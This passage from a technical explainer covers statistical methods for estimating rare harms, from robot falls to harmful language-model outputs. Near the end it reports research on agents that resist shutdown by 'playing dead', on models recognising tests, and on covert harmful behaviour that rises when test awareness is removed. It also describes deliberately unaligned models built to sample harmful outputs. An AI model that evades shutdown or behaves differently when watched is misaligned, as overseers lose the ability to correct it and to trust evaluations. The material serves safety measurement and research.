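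Testing robots takes a similar number of runs. He, Tian and colleagues (2026) simulated a four-legged Go2 robot walking over bumps and hollows in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*. The robot failed about once in 2,800 runs, so observing 100 failures would take about 280,000 plain runs. Failures included getting stuck and running out of time, so not every failure is a harm. Better policies take more runs to test. After further training, the failure rate fell to about one in 6,800, so the same precision would take about 680,000 runs.

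Every simulated run also has to end at some point. If the program stops each run after k steps and counts unfinished runs as safe, it estimates the probability of reaching a harmful state within k steps. The analyst should report the share of unfinished runs separately, because some of them might have reached a harmful state later.

### Making failures common on purpose

In importance sampling, the analyst simulates an altered process in which failures are common and then corrects for the alteration. Each run gets a weight, its probability under the true process divided by its probability under the altered one:

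estimate = (1/n) · Σᵢ wᵢ · hᵢ, where wᵢ = P(runᵢ)/Q(runᵢ).

Here hᵢ is 1 if run i reaches harm and 0 otherwise, P is the true process, and Q is the altered one. On average the estimate equals the true probability, because multiplying by P/Q cancels the effect of sampling from Q. This requires Q to give a positive probability to every harmful run that is possible under P.

On the long route, the delivery robot falls with probability 0.001. Suppose the analyst raises this to 0.5 in the simulation. Each fall then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each safe trip counts as zero. On average, half of the runs are falls, so the expected estimate is 0.5 · 0.002 = 0.001, the true probability. The only uncertainty is in the share of falls, which has a standard error of 5 percentage points with 100 runs, a relative error of 10%. Plain simulation needs about 100,000 runs for the same precision.

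If the analyst raised the fall probability to 1, every run would end in a fall and have a weight of 0.001, so a single run would give the exact answer. In general, the ideal altered process produces only failures, in the same proportions as the true process. But to build it, the analyst would need to know the probability being estimated. This isn't a problem for the long route, because its whole risk is one known number. In a realistic simulator, a fall results from hundreds of small random events, and the analyst knows the probability of each one but not their combined effect.

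Analysts therefore build altered processes from rough knowledge of which situations are likely to lead to harm. In the aircraft example, *Policy Validation* uses a coarse model to find the starting positions and climb rates that most often lead to a collision, then starts more runs from them. This produced 939 collisions, compared with 246 in the same number of unaltered runs. The estimate settled close to its final value within 10,000 runs. Altering the movements of the aircraft as well would have produced more collisions.

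He and colleagues trained a small network to predict which patches of ground would make the Go2 robot fail. At each step their program chose among 10,000 patches, picking the dangerous ones more often than plain simulation would and recording a weight to correct for this. At least 681 of about 120,000 matched runs of the original policy failed, compared with the roughly 43 failures plain simulation would have produced. The figure of one failure in 2,800 runs comes from these weighted runs.

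Unequal weights make a sample less informative. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which equals the number of runs when all the weights are the same. For 50 trials of a real robot arm picking up a banana, He and colleagues report an effective sample size of about 12. The estimated failure rate of the original policy was 11%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 17%.

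### When the altered process misses a way of failing

Suppose the robot's 0.1% risk on the long route has two causes. It tips over at a kerb with probability 0.06%, and a swing door knocks it over with probability 0.04%. The analyst knows only about the kerb and steers the simulated robot towards it, so half the runs end there. This also keeps the robot away from the door, which now knocks it over in only one run in a million.

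With 1,000 runs, the analyst will almost certainly see no accidents at the door. The estimate will be close to 0.06%, with an apparent relative standard error of about 3%, and nothing in the data will show that 40% of the risk is missing. About one analysis in a thousand will include a door accident. Its weight is 0.0004/0.000001, or 400, so it raises the estimate to about 40%. The average over all possible analyses is still exactly 0.1%, but a single analysis will almost always give an estimate that is too low. Reducing the true relative standard error to 10% would take about 16 million runs, 160 times as many as plain simulation needs.

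Zhao and Chen (2025), in *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling*, describe the same problem in a system with two queues, where every job passes through one server and then the other. The standard way to estimate how often the queues overflow is to simulate a busier system. This works for some paths to an overflow, but on others the weights vary so much that the estimate becomes useless. For certain arrival and service rates, no fixed choice of busier system is efficient.

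The usual protection is to draw a fraction α of the runs from the altered process and the rest from the true one, so that no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With an even split, the door accident has a weight of about 2 instead of 400. The cap prevents wild estimates, but 1,000 mixed runs still have an 82% chance of including no accident at the door.

Dietrich and colleagues use the cap W to prove an upper limit on the risk. With confidence 1 − β,

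risk ≤ z + √(2V · ln(2/β)/n) + 7W · ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1)),

where z is the weighted estimate and V the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. For 1,000 runs, W = 2 and 95% confidence, the last term alone is 1.7%, so the analyst who missed the door could not use this formula to certify 0.06%. If no run fails, the limit is almost six times as high as the binomial one. The method pays off when the altered process matches the failures well, because V is then small and the limit approaches the true risk in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. Dietrich and colleagues observed about these rates in a simulation of cars braking in traffic.

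### Splitting a rare event into steps

Multilevel splitting leaves the probabilities alone and reuses the runs that come closest to harm. The analyst chooses a score, such as the robot's tilt, and a series of rising levels that ends in the harmful state:

1. Start many runs and record the share that reaches the first level.
2. Save the state of each successful run at the moment it crosses that level.
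3. Start new runs from the saved states and record the share that reaches the next level.
4. Repeat up to the harmful state, then multiply the shares.

If a tenth of the runs pass each of six levels, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 runs per level, the standard error is about 23% of the estimate, provided the errors at each level are independent. This takes 6,000 partial runs, whereas plain simulation would need over 18 million full runs to reach the same standard error.

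The simulator must be able to save a state and continue from it with fresh random numbers. The score must also rise gradually as the simulation approaches harm. A robot that walks into an open lift shaft goes from no tilt to a fall in one step, so levels of tilt do not help. If the score favours one kind of accident, the saved states may all lead to that kind. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study in which Webb and colleagues used splitting to estimate how often a vision network violates a safety threshold.

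### Letting a program find the altered process

The cross-entropy method searches for a good altered process automatically. Suppose sideways pushes on a robot follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the robot falls when a push exceeds 5, so about one push in 3.5 million makes it fall. The program simulates pushes, takes the strongest 10%, and moves the centre of the bell curve to their average, weighted to correct for earlier moves. It repeats this until at least 10% of the pushes exceed 5, then moves the centre once more, using only those pushes.

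| Round | Centre of the bell curve | Strongest 10% exceed | Runs that end in a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 0.06% |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4.60 | 5% |
| 4 | 4.80 | 6.08 | 42% |
| Final sample | 5.19 | n/a | 57% |

The early rounds contain no falls, so the program must score the harmless runs by how close they came to one. It uses these rounds only to choose the process and computes the estimate from the final, weighted sample.

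If an equally strong push from the other side also knocks the robot over, one bell curve can't cover both directions. It may stay in the middle, where hardly any runs fail, or settle on one side, which gives an estimate of half the true risk. A mixture of bell curves could cover both sides, but the analyst rarely knows how many to use. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, start with about 20 components and let the program remove the ones it doesn't need. They also add a component that produces extreme values more often, to keep the search exploring, and gradually reduce its share. Their version was faster and more stable than the one they started from.

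### Finding a failure does not measure its frequency

In adversarial search, a program controls the random events and tries to make the policy fail. It might choose every gust of wind and patch of wet floor, with a bonus for choosing likely ones, so that it finds the most probable path to harm. Engineers call this falsification, because a single failure disproves the claim that the system never fails. Developers can use the path to repair the policy.

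A failure found this way could happen once in a hundred runs or once in ten billion. Yang and colleagues make the same point about language models, where finding a jailbreak prompt that produces a harmful answer does not establish how often the harm occurs. If the probability of every random event is known, the probability of the path is a lower bound on the total risk. For the stair policy, a single path accounts for most of the risk because the model is tiny. In a simulator with a thousand random events per run, even the most likely path to harm has almost no probability, and the total risk is spread over a huge number of similar paths.

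An unsuccessful search is also weak evidence of safety. If n plain runs produce no failure, the failure probability has an upper limit of about 3/n, but this formula doesn't apply to an optimiser's attempts because they are not random samples from the true process. Dietrich and colleagues note that search programs usually find only a limited share of the failures. The researchers explore where failures occur to build an altered process, then estimate the risk from fresh random runs.

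### When nobody can run the policy

A hospital can't test a new treatment policy on patients just to measure how many die, and it may not have a simulator it trusts, but it has records of what doctors did. Off-policy evaluation estimates the result of one policy from data that another policy produced. Its basic method is importance sampling with the logged policy as the altered process. If b(a | s) is the probability that the logged policy chose action a in state s, the weight of a run is the product, over all its steps, of π(a | s)/b(a | s). The transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out, so the analyst doesn't need to know them.

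Suppose a fleet of delivery robots chose the stairs at random on 10% of visits to the depot. To estimate the risk of the stair policy, the analyst ignores trips that used the long route, gives a weight of 10 to each trip that took the stairs once, and gives a weight of 100 to each trip that returned to the depot and took them again. If the robots had never used the stairs, as in the log of 100,000 long-route trips, the analyst could not estimate the risk by reweighting the data.

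Long runs are difficult because each step multiplies the weight. Suppose the logged policy chose between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new policy chooses them with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The two policies are fairly similar, and the average squared weight per step is only 1.04. After 100 steps, however, it is 1.04¹⁰⁰, or about 50, so 10,000 logged runs are only as informative as roughly 200 runs of the new policy itself. After 200 steps, they are as informative as about four. If the harm occurs in one run in a thousand, the log becomes useless well before 200 steps.

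Zhao and Chen describe two remedies from earlier research. One weights each state, rather than each whole path, by how much more often the new policy would visit it than the logged policy did. This can reduce the variance substantially, but the visit frequencies are usually unknown, so Zhao and Chen trained a neural network to learn their ratio for the queues they studied. Their estimates had lower errors than those from the standard method. The other remedy fits a model to the log and simulates the new policy in it, but if the model has the wrong form, the bias remains even with unlimited data.

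### A language model as a policy

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a decision model, the state is the prefix, which is the prompt and all the text so far. The action is the next token, and the policy is the language model's probability for each possible next token. The current prefix and the chosen token fully determine the next prefix, so for plain text all the randomness comes from the policy.

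Let g(x) be the probability that a harmful output follows prefix x. For finished texts, g is 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if not. For every other prefix,

g(x) = Σᵤ p(u | x) · g(xu),

where u runs over all tokens and xu is the prefix with u added. This is the same averaging rule that gives the robot's reach probability. For example, suppose a model begins its answer to a dangerous request with "Sure" once in 1,000 times and then gives harmful instructions 30% of the time. After any other beginning it does so once in 100,000 times. The total is 0.001 · 0.3 + 0.999 · 0.00001, or about 0.031%, and nearly all of it comes through a rare first word.

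The equation cannot be solved exactly in practice, so analysts have to estimate the probability by sampling. For example, GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. That allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens, which is too many to enumerate.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a narrower problem, estimating how often a model's most likely next token is a given target when inputs are drawn at random. They used importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the target. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), this search often finds no such input for the rarest targets, so the estimate is zero. The newer paper expresses the probability as a product of conditional probabilities, one for each rising score level, as in multilevel splitting.

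### The same question, asked 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) keep the prompt fixed and study how the answer varies at random. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models and used another model to judge the answers.

| Model | Harmful single answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% of requests |
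| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one answer per request would miss most of this, and it would rate the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the Qwen model as equally safe. However, the figures in the right-hand column depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce a figure of about 63% from those errors alone. Olmo's low figure suggests the judge makes fewer mistakes than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

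To save samples, Angell and colleagues built an unsafe version of each model by adding the average difference between its internal activations on safe and unsafe examples as it generated text. The program can also mix in the original model's probabilities, or return to the original model after the first few tokens, which keeps the importance weights moderate. They chose the settings with a version of the cross-entropy method, using a tenth of the requests. The weighted estimates matched those from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The comparison can't show how well the method works for much rarer outputs, because 10,000 plain samples would usually contain none.

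### Iterative Unalignment

Yang and colleagues went much further down, to events with a probability of about one in a billion. Their altered process is the language model itself with slightly changed weights. A program they call Iterative Unalignment trains it as follows:

1. Generate 128 texts with the current altered model.
2. Score each text with a surrogate, a quantity that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely.
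3. Subtract a penalty for departing from the original model's next-token probabilities.
4. Change the weights slightly to improve the result.
5. Strengthen the penalty if the importance weights have become too unequal, and relax it otherwise.
6. Repeat 300 times, then freeze the model, generate fresh texts and weight them.

The surrogate lets training start without any examples of the event. If the event is that a certain token appears somewhere in the text, the surrogate is that token's log-probability averaged over all positions, whether or not the token appears. Without the penalty, the model would learn to produce the token in only one or two ways.

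The tests covered 319 events. In 246, the text had to contain a given token, in ten it had to contain several tokens, and in 63 a simple classifier had to rate it as profane. The models were GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). The texts were 10 to 50 tokens long.

Checking an estimate of one in a billion by plain simulation would take about 100 billion texts per event. Yang and colleagues avoided this with a method that works for tokens. For each ordinary text, they added up the probability that the target would come next at every position where it had not yet appeared. Every text then contributes to the estimate, even if it doesn't contain the target. About a million texts gave reference values with errors of around 1% for the rarest tokens.

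The table gives results for GPT-2 Small. To meet the accuracy requirement, 95% of estimates must fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. For plain simulation, this means seeing at least one event, so the number of samples needed again follows the 3/p rule.

| Event | Probability | Plain samples | Samples with the altered model | Gain in computing time, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
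| "the", "was", "and" in order | 0.26% | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02 times |
| "the", "was", "village" in order | 1 in 170,000 | 521,000 | 512 | 8 times |
| "the", "was", "connect" in order | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| "the", "was", "connect" in any order | 1 in 270,000 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| Ten single tokens, 50-token texts (average) | between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |

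For single tokens in the range of the last row, the average gain stayed above 800 times at every text length and accuracy level reported. For common events, training takes far more computation than it saves. The gain is much smaller when several tokens must appear, especially if they can appear in any order, because the altered model then has to cover many more ways of producing the event.

The estimates are still rough. For events less likely than one in 10 million, 95% of the estimates made with 128 samples were within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true probability, a factor of about 16, on average across events. A true probability of one in 100 million could be estimated as one in 6 million or one in 1.6 billion. This accuracy is sometimes enough to tell a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to check a limit that the policy only just meets.

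It is harder to judge whether the method would work for real harms. The experiments used a surrogate that directly targeted the event. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes a database, Yang and colleagues suggest using the delete command as the surrogate, since the harm can't happen without it. In a preliminary test, the error grew as the surrogate and the event diverged. Errors were also generally larger for Gemma-2 than for GPT-2, and both models are far smaller than today's leading ones. The program also can't detect a way of failing that neither its surrogate nor its samples have reached, because the observed weights may look even when a large part of the risk is missing.

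*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no training. It cuts a text at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and tends to keep the new version if it scores higher. Yang and colleagues tried this on five of their token events with 1.4 times the computing time. It was accurate at a probability of one in 1,600 and within a factor of two at one in 87,000, but it found nothing at one in 560,000 or below. A specialist might get better results, because Dorman and colleagues designed the method mainly to map the distribution of scores, and Yang and colleagues did not tune its settings for each event.

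Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) also avoid training in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They sample only from the original model and regularly move the sampling effort to prefixes that seem more likely to lead to the event, much as in multilevel splitting. They report better efficiency and reliability than plain sampling on safety-related tasks, including with large modern models. The score used to choose prefixes probably matters a lot. When Yang and colleagues tested a related method with their own surrogate, it was slightly less efficient than plain sampling because the repeated selection left too few different prefixes.

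### From a few hundred prompts to a deployment

These estimates are all for a fixed prompt, so they don't account for which prompts people will send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to estimate the risk of the worst prompt in a much larger deployment. They measure the probability of a harmful output for each test prompt, even if it is tiny, and then look at how the highest of these probabilities grow with the number of prompts.

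Under their rule, −log Q(n) falls as a power of n, where Q(n) is the probability of a harmful output that only one prompt in n exceeds. Suppose this probability is 10⁻⁶ for the top prompt in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the top prompt in 1,000. Using ten times as many prompts has then cut the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If this continues, the exponent is 2.67 for 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 prompts would produce a harmful output about 1.7% of the time. A test that ran each of the 1,000 prompts once would probably show no harmful outputs.

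Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some must have been off by far more. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts. To keep the checks practical, most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which is only a stand-in for useful instructions. Each forecast depends on the ten highest probabilities in the test, so a different random set of prompts can change it considerably.

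The extrapolation also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the probability for another.

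## How errors in the model change the answer

Exact calculation, bounds and simulation all give the probability of harm in a model, so if the model is wrong, a better algorithm will not correct the result. The check is weakest when the analyst uses the planner's own model, which is often the only one available. Suppose the robot's decision model gives a 1% chance of a fall per crossing, but the true rate is 3%. The planner chooses the stairs because the model makes the risk look low. The analyst then uses the same 1% to calculate a reach probability of 1.1%, although the true figure is 3.3%.

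*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) shows that the safety guarantee weakens when the model is less well known. It uses a shield, a program that replaces an action when the risk after it is too high. With the true transition probabilities, the shield guarantees safety from the start of training. With probabilities estimated from data, the guarantee becomes statistical. A third version learns the risk directly from experience, and its estimates become correct only in the long run. For large problems, Goodall and Belardinelli use DreamerV3, a program that learns a model of its environment and trains a policy on runs simulated with that model. The shield estimates risk with the same learned model, so they promise safety there only "under correct model calibration".

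### Why planners choose underestimated risks

A planner is more likely to choose an action if an error in the model makes the action look too safe. If an error makes an action look too dangerous, the planner avoids it, and the error doesn't hurt anyone. So even if the errors balance out over all the available actions, the chosen actions are more dangerous on average than the model predicts.

With a penalty of 200 for a fall, the stairs are the better route if the fall rate per crossing is below about 1.37%. Suppose the true rate is 2%, so the robot should take the long route. If the designer estimates the rate from 300 crossings, the expected number of falls is six, but there is a 28% chance of seeing four or fewer. The planner then chooses the stairs, and the check gives a reach probability of 1.5% or less when the true one is 2.2%.

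The effect grows with the number of options. Suppose a building has 20 staircases, each with a true fall rate of 1%, and the designer has records of 300 crossings of each. There is a 63% chance that at least one staircase has no recorded falls. The lowest of the 20 recorded rates averages 0.13%, about an eighth of the true rate, even though each recorded rate is correct on average. With 30,000 crossings per staircase, the lowest rate would average 0.89%.

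Real staircases differ, so choosing the one with the best record is still sensible, but using that record to estimate its risk is a mistake. The analyst can avoid this by using half of the data to choose the staircase and the other half to estimate its risk, or by observing new crossings after the choice. Either method removes only the selection effect. If all the crossings took place on dry days, both halves will understate the risk in the rain.

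### From 300 crossings to a range of risks

Suppose the 1% fall rate in the robot's model came from three falls in 300 crossings. The exact binomial method gives a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%. If the chance of returning to the depot is 9%, the reach probability is the fall rate divided by 0.91, or about 0.2% to 3.2%. That means an expected 2 to 32 falls per thousand stair trips, compared with 11 in the original calculation.

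Although this range is wide, the stairs are probably the more dangerous route. The log for the long route records 100 falls in 100,000 trips, which puts that route's risk between about 0.08% and 0.12%. The data don't show which route is optimal, because the interval for the fall rate contains the threshold of 1.37%.

How much other errors matter depends on the rest of the model. If 27 of the 300 crossings ended back at the depot, the return rate is also uncertain, from about 6% to 13%, but this barely changes the result. In the building where 90% of crossings end back at the depot, the robot makes many attempts, and the errors in the return rate and the fall rate multiply. The calculated risk there was 10%, but with 270 returns and three falls in 300 crossings, it could be anywhere from about 1.5% to over 40%.

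### Letting an adversary choose the probabilities

An interval Markov decision process replaces each transition probability with a range. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) specifies that, for each action in a state, the lower limits must add up to at most 1 and the upper limits to at least 1. Otherwise, no set of probabilities would fit the ranges. An imaginary adversary then picks the worst probabilities within these ranges. Buffet's *Fast Reachability Analysis for Uncertain SSPs* describes this as a game in which the planner chooses a policy and the adversary chooses a model.

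The standard method of solution is robust value iteration, which *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) notes is available in PRISM and Storm. To find the highest reach probability, each round does the following for every state and action:

1. Give each possible next state its lowest allowed probability.
2. Rank the next states by their current reach probability.
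3. Hand out the remaining probability from the top of the ranking, filling each state up to its limit, until the total is 1.
4. Average the reach probabilities with these weights, as in ordinary value iteration.

To find the lowest reach probability, the program starts from the bottom of the ranking. The table shows both results for one crossing of the stairs.

| Result of a crossing | Allowed range | Worst case | Best case |
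|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 0.2% to 2.9% | 2.9% | 0.2% |
| Back to the depot | 6% to 13% | 11.1% | 6.6% |
| Goal | 86% to 93.2% | 86% | 93.2% |
| Reach probability of the stair policy | n/a | 3.3% | 0.2% |

In the worst case, the return rate is limited to 11.1% because the goal's probability must be at least 86%. A robust planner chooses the action with the best worst case. With the penalty of 200, the expected loss could reach about 8.8 on the stairs but only about 5.2 on the long route, so the planner chooses the long route. If the original 1% was right, this choice increases the expected loss by 0.8 per trip.

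The bounds can be loose because the interval model lets the probabilities for each state and action vary independently. Buffet points out that this assumption allows the worst model to be chosen one state and action at a time, but makes the set of possible models too large when it is false. Suppose the robot's weight sits either too far forward, which gives a 3% risk going down and 0.5% going up, or too far back, which gives the reverse. A trip with one flight up and one down has a risk of about 3.5% either way. The interval model also allows 0.5% for both flights or 3% for both, so it gives a range from 1.0% to 5.9%.

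Rare events are harder to handle. The worn machine part was equally likely to fail or be replaced, so its risk of failure was 50%. If the analyst has seen neither event, the intervals for both probabilities start at zero. The adversary can then set the probability of replacement to zero, which makes eventual failure certain, or set the probability of failure to zero. The risk can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and only more data or engineering knowledge can narrow that range.

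### What a model learned from data can guarantee

If the intervals come from data, the guarantee is typically that, with a stated confidence, every true probability lies within its interval, and therefore the true reach probability lies within the calculated bounds. In *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) derive guarantees for models learned from samples, including guarantees for requirements about endless runs. They find that whether the standard methods carry over depends sharply on the structure of the intervals.

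The confidence level has to apply to all the intervals at once. For a model with 1,000 estimated probabilities, the simplest way to have 95% confidence in the whole set is to calculate each interval at 99.995% confidence. At that level, three falls in 300 crossings are compatible with a fall rate of up to 5.7%, twice the earlier limit. The analyst needs more data to make the interval as narrow as it was before.

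The data also can't show which transitions are impossible. If the robot never rolled into the lift shaft in 300 crossings, the probability could still be as high as 1%. A worst-case calculation that allowed for this much error in every state could make almost any policy look dangerous. Some methods therefore require a list of the possible transitions in advance. The learning algorithm in *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) takes this list as an input and learns only the probabilities. This is reasonable for a board game, where the rules supply the list. For a robot in a hospital, somebody has to write the list, and omitting a transition that leads to harm makes the calculated probability of harm too low, as does failing to label a harmful state.

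### When the argument itself is wrong

An interval covers errors of sampling, but the analyst may also have left out a variable, copied a number wrongly or used a faulty program. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated risk is really a conditional probability, the probability of harm if the argument behind the calculation is sound. Let X be the harm and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

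P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

Suppose an analyst calculates a risk of 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is 10⁻³. The total is

0.99 · 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 · 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 · 10⁻⁵,

which is eleven times the calculated risk. About 91% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the calculation itself more precise would hardly help.

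A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than calculated. Ord and colleagues reply that if the calculated risk is tiny, almost any other value is higher. For moderate risks, the correction makes little difference. For example, the stair policy has a calculated risk of 1.1%. If there is a 1% chance that this calculation is flawed, and the risk would then be 5%, the total risk is 1.14%.

To estimate how likely a flaw is, Ord and colleagues split an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. For the robot, the theory includes the Markov assumption, the model is the decision model, and the calculations are what PRISM or Storm does with it. If an error in the calculations is independent of the other two, then

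P(A) = P(theory adequate) · P(model adequate | theory adequate) · P(calculations correct).

The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test is an example of a model failure. The designers understood the physics and knew the stakes were high, but they left out the reactions of lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the actual yield was 15.

The evidence on how often calculations are wrong is old and indirect. Ord and colleagues cite these figures:

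| Kind of work | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, retracted | 0.006% |
| The same, if every journal got the scrutiny of the top ones | 0.1% to 1% |
| Hospital drug doses | 1% to 2% |
| Statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | 11% |
| Spreadsheets in real use | about 88% |

The rates differ so much because they measure different things. Journals retract only papers with noticeable and serious errors, so retractions give a lower limit on the error rate. Most of the 11% were slips in rounding or copying, and many of those, like many spreadsheet errors, probably didn't change a conclusion. Error rates for model checkers are a more direct comparison. In tests by Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, about 6% of Storm's answers from plain value iteration were wrong, although some of the benchmark problems were included because they are difficult.

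A longer argument has more steps that could contain an error. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in it. Even with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error at each step, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far more than the calculated risk. After the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a real flaw. The analysis treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would be alive to observe the alternative. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can still reach a true conclusion, so the share of flawed arguments overstates how often the answer is badly wrong.

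The obvious objection is that the last two inputs are guesses. For a calculated risk of 10⁻⁶, the total depends on them as follows:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | 0.1% chance of a flaw | 1% chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 · 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 · 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻³ | 2.0 · 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 · 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻¹ | 1.0 · 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 · 10⁻³ |

The totals differ by a factor of a thousand, so reporting any one of them as the risk would be misleading. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody is likely to have accurate inputs, so in their discussion of the Large Hadron Collider they work backwards from an acceptable risk. If society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths, P(X | not A) · P(not A) would have to be below 1.5 · 10⁻⁷. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the risk given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%, and they see no argument for so low a figure. This seems the better use of the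 formula, because the people responsible can see what they would have to believe to accept the calculated risk, and can then look for evidence on that.

A second argument helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If each has a 1% chance of a flaw, both are flawed in only 0.01% of cases, and the total in the first example drops to 1.1 · 10⁻⁶. PRISM, Storm, a certificate checker and a simulation are not independent when all four use the same table of probabilities. If they all give 1.1%, that is good evidence that the calculations are correct but no evidence that the table is.

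Ord and colleagues also suggest testing a model on smaller, more common events. The robot's model predicts that 9% of crossings end back at the depot, or about 90 in 1,000. If the log shows 150 returns in 1,000 crossings, something in the model is wrong, and the analyst can discover this without waiting for a fall. But a model can predict the returns perfectly and still have the wrong fall rate.

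### A slightly different environment

A model that is accurate for the building where the designer tested the robot may be wrong for another building. If the model assigns at most a share δ of the probability to the wrong next state at each step, its probability of harm within k steps is off by at most kδ, because the model and the real system can be matched step by step so that they first diverge with probability at most δ at each step. With δ at 0.01% and 1,000 steps, the bound is 10 percentage points.

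With an unlimited horizon, a tiny change in the model can take the reach probability from 0 to 1. If a robot stays on its charger forever, a model that treats chargers as safe gives a reach probability of 0. But if the real charger has a one in a billion chance of starting a fire at each step, a fire is certain eventually, so the true probability is 1.

*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) studies a related question, whether an AI agent that lets itself be shut down in one environment will also do so in a similar one. The paper represents shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent can't leave. It compares two decision models using a bisimulation metric, which treats two states as close if their rewards are similar and the same actions lead to states that are also close.

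The first result applies when every policy within ε of the best expected reward reaches shutdown in at most N steps on average. In a sufficiently similar decision model, every policy within ε/2 of the best then reaches shutdown in at most N + 1 steps on average. The result also requires that no unsafe state in the new model closely resembles a safe one.

Gunter and colleagues show what happens without this condition. They take a safe model and redirect every transition into shutdown to a new state, where the agent earns a tiny reward and has a tiny chance of leaving at each step. The model has hardly changed by the metric, but the agent now "plays dead" and never shuts down. If the chance of leaving is one in a million per step, a test that runs for 1,000 steps after the apparent shutdown will miss the difference 99.9% of the time.

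Their second result covers a fixed policy, such as a trained language model, and limits how fast the probability of shutdown can fall as the environment changes. The limit is weak. For a system with one shutdown state and a 1% chance of shutting down at each step, the formula allows the probability of shutdown to fall by about 10,100 times the size of the change. Changes in the transition probabilities that add up to one in a million could then lower it by 1 percentage point, although the actual drop in such a simple system would be about 200 times smaller. The formula also holds only for small enough changes, and Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that these may be too small for any practical test. They also acknowledge that an agent could resist shutdown for a while and do damage before it complies.

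### Systems that recognise a test

For a language model, Gunter and colleagues measure the difference between testing and real use by how far apart the inputs are in the model's internal representation. They expect this distance to grow as models improve, because a more capable model is better at telling the two apart. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found such a difference in Llama-3.3-70B, where a linear classifier applied to the model's internal activations could separate test prompts from prompts in real use.

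This matters if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding such awareness reduced it.

Anthropic measured this awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. An investigator with access to the model's internal activations reviewed transcripts of its behaviour, and a judge scored how far the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. According to Anthropic's report on the model, quoted in the post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43% of transcripts had a high score, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for hardly estimating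 the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

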